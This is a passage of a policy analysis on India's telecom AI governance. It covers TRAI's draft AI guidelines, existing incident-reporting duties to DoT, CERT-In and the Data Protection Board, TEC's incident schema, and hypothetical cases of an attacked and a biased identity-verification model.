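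MyOperator, a company that provides phone systems to other businesses, warned of a "disproportionate impact on legitimate businesses" in its *Comments on TCCCPR (3rd Amendment) Regulations, 2026* (2026). It supported the general direction of the amendment but asked for a safe harbour for platforms, with the sender of a message primarily liable. Without one, a platform could suffer because of one bad client, and perhaps its other clients could too.

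TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, seems to understand the problem. In September he said that systems that automatically classify people as risks need suitable thresholds, safeguards and ways to review a decision, The Pioneer reported. The AI draft would ask for similar checks. But operators would be required to pass on an AI's flag within two hours, while the guidelines would only advise them to test whether the AI flags the right people. If TRAI makes just one part of the AI guidelines binding, it should be the testing and correction of these filters. The simplest way would be to add this requirement to the spam amendment, which is already a regulation and is apparently still unfinished.

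### Whether the guidelines would harden

Many lawyers would tell an operator to treat the guidelines as binding anyway. JSA (2025) described the national guidelines as a "strategic window for responsible self-regulation before mandatory, binding rules are introduced". A company that builds its procedures now will have less to do if binding rules follow. Once it has a board-approved policy, its own auditors will check whether staff follow it. After a bad outage, a court or regulator could also ask why the company ignored TRAI's published advice, and the company would find it hard to justify this by saying the advice was optional.

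The spam rules support this view, since within three years TRAI went from ordering operators to deploy AI to proposing that they disconnect people based on its results. But they are an imperfect precedent because TRAI used binding orders on spam from the start. Spam also annoys hundreds of millions of people, who complain about it constantly, whereas hardly anyone will complain that an operator's AI committee did not meet.

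RBI's guidance on models is also advisory in form, but RBI can enforce it by threatening a bank's licence. TRAI can inspect operators, but it needs DoT to threaten their licences. So Jio and Airtel will probably adopt most of the guidelines, since they have compliance staff and a lot to lose, while many small internet providers will probably file a copied policy or do nothing. The reporting duty could become binding on all operators fairly soon, because TRAI needs only section 12 to enforce it.

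The final text will be the first good evidence of whether the guidelines bind operators. If it cites section 13 or section 36, operators will have to obey it or challenge it. If it cites no power but comes with a reporting form and an order under section 12, the reporting will be mandatory and the rest will be advice. The use of the word "shall" is weak evidence either way.

After that, if TRAI asks every operator to submit its AI policy and its list of high-risk systems by a fixed date, that would show it means to check. Publishing how many replied would show the same. A request from DoT for advice on an AI condition would be a stronger sign, because it would start the process that leads to penalties in the tens of millions. If a year passes after the final version with no request, no audit and no operator publicly faulted, it would be fair to conclude that the guidelines are optional.

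## Where telecom AI failures would have to be reported

Telecom operators already have to report cyberattacks to two government bodies within six hours, but they do not have to tell anyone when their AI steadily gives one group of customers worse service. TRAI's draft would require them to report serious AI failures, which makes incident reporting a good test of whether several separate regulators can work as one system.

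### What the existing laws miss

Agarwal and Nene examined the reporting of telecom AI failures before TRAI published its draft, in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2026). Avinash Agarwal works at the Department of Telecommunications (DoT) and Manisha Nene at a defence ministry institute, though the views in the study are their own. They defined a telecom AI incident, then read India's cybersecurity, telecom and data protection laws to see which incidents each would cover. They also reviewed the public databases of AI failures. They did not count real failures in Indian networks, and they acknowledge that data on these failures is scarce because nobody has to report them.

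Their definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes bias in automated processes even when the service keeps running. They give 22 examples. Five are cybersecurity incidents, such as fooling the AI that looks for intruders, and five are misuses of personal data, such as a chatbot that reveals a customer's details. The other twelve are neither. In one, a model schedules a network restart at the busiest time of day. In another, a model repairs an outage in the wrong order, so the people who most need service wait longest.

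The study also describes a fault that ordinary testing would miss in beamforming software, which aims an antenna's signal at the people using it. Suppose engineers train the software mostly on data from users along one diagonal of a square area, then test it on more data from the same diagonal. The software passes, but people elsewhere in the square get a weaker signal.

None of the three sets of laws would require anyone to report that fault. The 2013 rules for CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, list security incidents, such as unauthorised access to data, as reportable. DoT's telecom cyber security rules of 2024 apply to events with a "real or potential risk on telecom cyber security". The data protection law applies when someone compromises personal data. Agarwal and Nene conclude that these laws cover attacks and data breaches but not bias, drift or degraded performance. They add that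 the existing duties are designed to stop an immediate threat and do little to help the industry learn from its failures.

The study's conclusion is convincing for bias and somewhat less so for outages. CERT-In's rules define a "cyber incident" broadly, and the study accepts that a complete network outage caused by AI would fit the definition. It is less clear whether a partial outage would, like the one near the bus terminal in the earlier example. The operator's lawyers would probably argue that it wasn't a cyber incident because there was no attack.

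The study makes eight proposals, the main one being that DoT's rules should require operators to report high-risk AI incidents. An existing body, such as TEC or TRAI, would keep an anonymised database of these incidents and penalise operators that fail to report. The study also recommends regular risk assessments, a common way to classify incidents, legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and AI checks in the certification of telecom equipment. The remaining proposals concern confidentiality and international cooperation.

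Two of these ideas conflict. The study proposes that vendors and operators volunteer information, but to a body that can also punish them. The study itself lists fear of the regulator as one reason companies keep quiet.

TRAI seems to have read the study. In explaining its reasons for the draft, it lists the same three risks in the same order (bias, model drift and adversarial attacks) and raises the same concern about "systemic interactions" and critical components. Much of the draft resembles RBI's rules for banks, but the reporting duty may come more from this study.

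### TEC's standard for recording incidents

TEC has already produced the common classification called for in the study. Agarwal and Nene had argued in an earlier paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), that existing databases lacked the detail and structure for consistent records. A schema is the list of fields in each record, and a taxonomy is the set of categories used to fill them in. Agarwal listed TEC as an affiliation on the paper.

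TEC's mid-2025 draft had fields for the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. Grover (2025) reported in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* that the draft covered system failures, unexpected results and the harmful effects of automated decisions. That last category would include a model that wrongly rejects older customers, even without a security breach.

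TEC had released the final standard by 24 December 2025, according to *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025). TEC is not the telecom regulator, although the headline calls it that.

The standard gained official status in April 2026, when the Gazette of India (2026) listed it as TEC 57090:2025 under section 19 of the Telecommunications Act 2023. The notice describes it as a standard "for telecommunication equipment", although an incident database is not ordinarily considered equipment. The notice does not require anyone to use the standard, so it appears to be voluntary. That would fit the draft, which Digital Watch described as favouring self-regulation and learning from incidents over penalising the people who report them.

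TRAI could make the standard compulsory for operators by naming it as the "prescribed" format for incident reports, provided the reporting duty is binding. None of the press reports on TRAI's draft mentions the standard, although it had been published in the Gazette six months earlier.

TEC also planned to take its approach to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecom agency. The ITU is working on a similar schema that computers can exchange, for cable broadband networks. India is taking part in that work, and the Department of Telecommunications' *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) was on the agenda for a July meeting.

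### The ombudsman from IIT Madras

TEC's standard covers how to record an incident. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) also covers who reports it, who checks the report and who acts on it. Raju and Ravindran work at the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, and Ravindran chaired the committee that wrote the national guidelines.

Under the proposal, an independent ombudsman would oversee a "federated" database, in which sectors and regions keep their own records, all searchable through a national database. Developers and users of high-risk public systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily work. Citizens could report too, and software would collect cases from news stories and legal documents. Sector regulators would then establish who was liable, and could fine a company or have a system taken out of use.

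Citizen reports would be valuable for uses of AI that have no regulator. A job applicant who suspects a hiring filter would at least have somewhere to report it. But the framework may be too broad to run well. Its definition of an incident includes deepfakes, misinformation and threats to national security, and a reporting duty on every organisation that uses AI at work could cover a shop with a chatbot, so the ombudsman might spend most of its time sorting reports.

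The national guidelines, which came out a month later, proposed less. They planned an incident database only for the medium term and did not propose an ombudsman. They also kept complaints out of the database, whereas Raju and Ravindran would let people escalate unresolved complaints to the national level.

The federated design would suit a country that relies on sector regulators. TRAI's draft would have operators keep their own incident databases, so a national system could search those without operators having to enter everything again. This would work only if the databases used the same fields, which TRAI has not yet specified.

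### The duties that already exist

DoT's rules set a six-hour deadline, according to the study by Agarwal and Nene. CERT-In set the same deadline in its directions of April 2022, whose list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. The deadlines for data breaches come from the data protection rules of November 2025 and will apply from May 2027. The last row of the table shows what TRAI's draft would add.

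| Recipient | Trigger | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoT | Event with a real or potential risk to telecom cyber security | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours: users affected, duration, area, remedy |
| CERT-In | Cybersecurity incident on its list | Within 6 hours | Whatever CERT-In asks for |
| Data Protection Board | Personal data breach | Without delay | Within 72 hours: causes, remedies, notices to customers |
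| Affected customers | Breach of their personal data | Without delay | – |
| TRAI, under its draft | AI incident that the operator grades as critical or high | Not yet set | Not yet set |

DoT's second set of rules, for critical telecom infrastructure, also requires reports of security incidents within six hours. All the existing duties apply only when there is a security problem or a data breach, while TRAI's would apply when the AI fails.

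### An attack on a vendor's model

Suppose TRAI finalises its draft guidelines unchanged, and in June 2027 an operator is using a vendor's model to check customers' identities. When someone asks for a replacement SIM, the model compares a new selfie with the photograph on file. Attackers find a way to fool it with altered pictures, then break into the vendor's server and copy the photographs and identity documents of 12,000 people. They also damage the model, which begins to reject genuine customers and locks 30,000 of them out of their accounts. The operator discovers all this at nine on a Monday morning.

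The operator must report to both DoT and CERT-In by three that afternoon. The vendor must also report to CERT-In, because the agency's directions cover companies in general. By nine on Tuesday, the operator must tell DoT how many users were affected, in what area, and how it is responding.

The operator must also send the Data Protection Board a first description without delay and a detailed report by nine on Thursday. It must tell the 12,000 customers what happened and how they can protect themselves. The operator has these duties even though the records leaked from the vendor's server, because it decided why and how to use the data. If the attack had come in January 2027, this law would not have required the operator to report it to the Board or the customers.

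If the operator grades the incident as critical or high, as it surely should, TRAI's draft would require another report. TRAI has not yet set the form or deadline for that report. The operator would also have to enter the incident in one database and the harm to locked-out customers in another.

In this case, the government would learn little new about the attack from TRAI's report, but the report would be useful for explaining the model's part in the failure. The other reports mainly cover what the intruders did and whose data they took. TRAI could ask why the model accepted altered pictures, whether the operator had tested for that, and which version of the model was running. Other operators using the same product would benefit from the answers.

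A few people would have to write several overlapping reports while also trying to restore service. TRAI could reduce this burden by giving operators a week or more for its report. The government would already have its early warning, and an explanation written within six hours would mostly be guesswork.

### A biased model with no breach

Now suppose nobody attacks the model, but it is bad at matching older people's faces with photographs taken ten years ago. In a year, 100,000 customers over the age of 60 use the check. The model wrongly rejects 6% of them, compared with 1% of younger customers. That is 5,000 more wrongful rejections than there would be at the younger customers' rate, or about 14 a day across the country.

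The operator would not have to report the fault to DoT or CERT-In, because it poses no security risk. The Data Protection Board would not receive a report either, since nobody has leaked, lost or misused any personal data. Most of the 5,000 customers would show an identity card at a shop without knowing that other people had the same problem.

Some customers who were locked out of their accounts would complain. TRAI's complaint rules of November 2026 provide for faster appeals and penalties of up to 2 million rupees for mishandled cases, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI mandates AI-led complaint centres, 16-hour human support* (2026). Operators must run AI-enabled complaint centres around the clock, with human support for 16 hours a day. A customer locked out by an AI system at night may therefore have to report the problem to another AI system. The rules could help that customer get back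 into the account, but someone would still have to notice that many similar complaints came from people over 60.

That leaves TRAI's draft as the only document that could require a report, and even under the draft the operator might not have to send one. As with the chatbot's wrong answers, that depends on whether the operator grades the rejections separately or together. The incident also has no obvious starting point, so a deadline measured in hours would make little sense.

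TRAI could address this by asking operators to compare error rates by age and region every quarter, and to treat a large difference as an incident in itself. Operators already hold customers' dates of birth and addresses, so the comparison would take little work. It would not reveal bias by caste or religion unless operators collected more sensitive data, which would create a privacy problem.

### How much of the gap the draft closes

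The draft would close the reporting gap for large, sudden failures. An operator would have to report a serious outage caused by its own AI, even if no attack or leak was involved. The study asked for mandatory reports only of high-risk incidents. TRAI goes further in one respect, since operators would have to record and investigate all incidents, according to EconoTimes.

The reporting gap would mostly remain for slow or scattered harm until TRAI defines its severity grades. Agarwal and Nene criticise the European Union's AI Act on similar grounds. The Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, which would exclude nearly every telecom failure the study describes. TRAI would recreate the problem if it reserved its top two grades for long outages.

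Several of the study's other proposals do not appear in the reports on TRAI's draft, including legal protection for good-faith reports, a shared and anonymised database, and a channel for vendors. The vendor channel matters most, because when a vendor's model fails older customers at one operator, the vendor will often be the only company that knows who else uses it.

### What a single form would need

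India could avoid much of the duplication by letting operators report an incident once, through a single portal that forwards the report to each body. The portal would need a short common form covering what happened, when, which system was involved and how many people were affected. Each body could then add its own questions and deadlines. The form would also need a single reference number for each incident, because otherwise government statistics could count the attack on the identification model as four incidents.

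The form should name the vendor, the model and the version, a detail the study found missing from existing databases. TEC's standard is the natural starting point for telecom. For other industries, India could also use ISO/IEC 25870, a planned international standard for describing the AI system and the harm in an incident report. The US standards agency NIST says the ISO/IEC standard's developers have studied reporting systems for medical devices and cybersecurity, and want the standard to remain compatible with the OECD's framework.

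A portal would have legal force only if each body accepted a report made there as meeting its own requirement. CERT-In and the Data Protection Board fall under MeitY, while DoT belongs to the Ministry of Communications, so two ministries would have to agree. They would also need to control who can see which information. TRAI does not need 12,000 people's identity documents, and details of an unrepaired weakness could help another attacker.

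*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses two further choices: whether a regulator should receive the reports, and whether they should cover near misses. Suppose an engineer tests a vendor's update, finds it would lock out thousands of customers, and refuses to install it. Nobody was harmed, but the warning would be useful to another operator about to install the same update. Companies would probably share such warnings more readily with TEC, which writes standards, than with TRAI, which can seek penalties. India could have companies send mandatory reports to TRAI and voluntary ones to TEC, as long as both used the same form.

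Even a very good telecom reporting system would miss failures in other sectors. If the same identification model also rejected a payments bank's older customers, RBI's June draft would not have required a report, and TRAI could not demand the bank's records.
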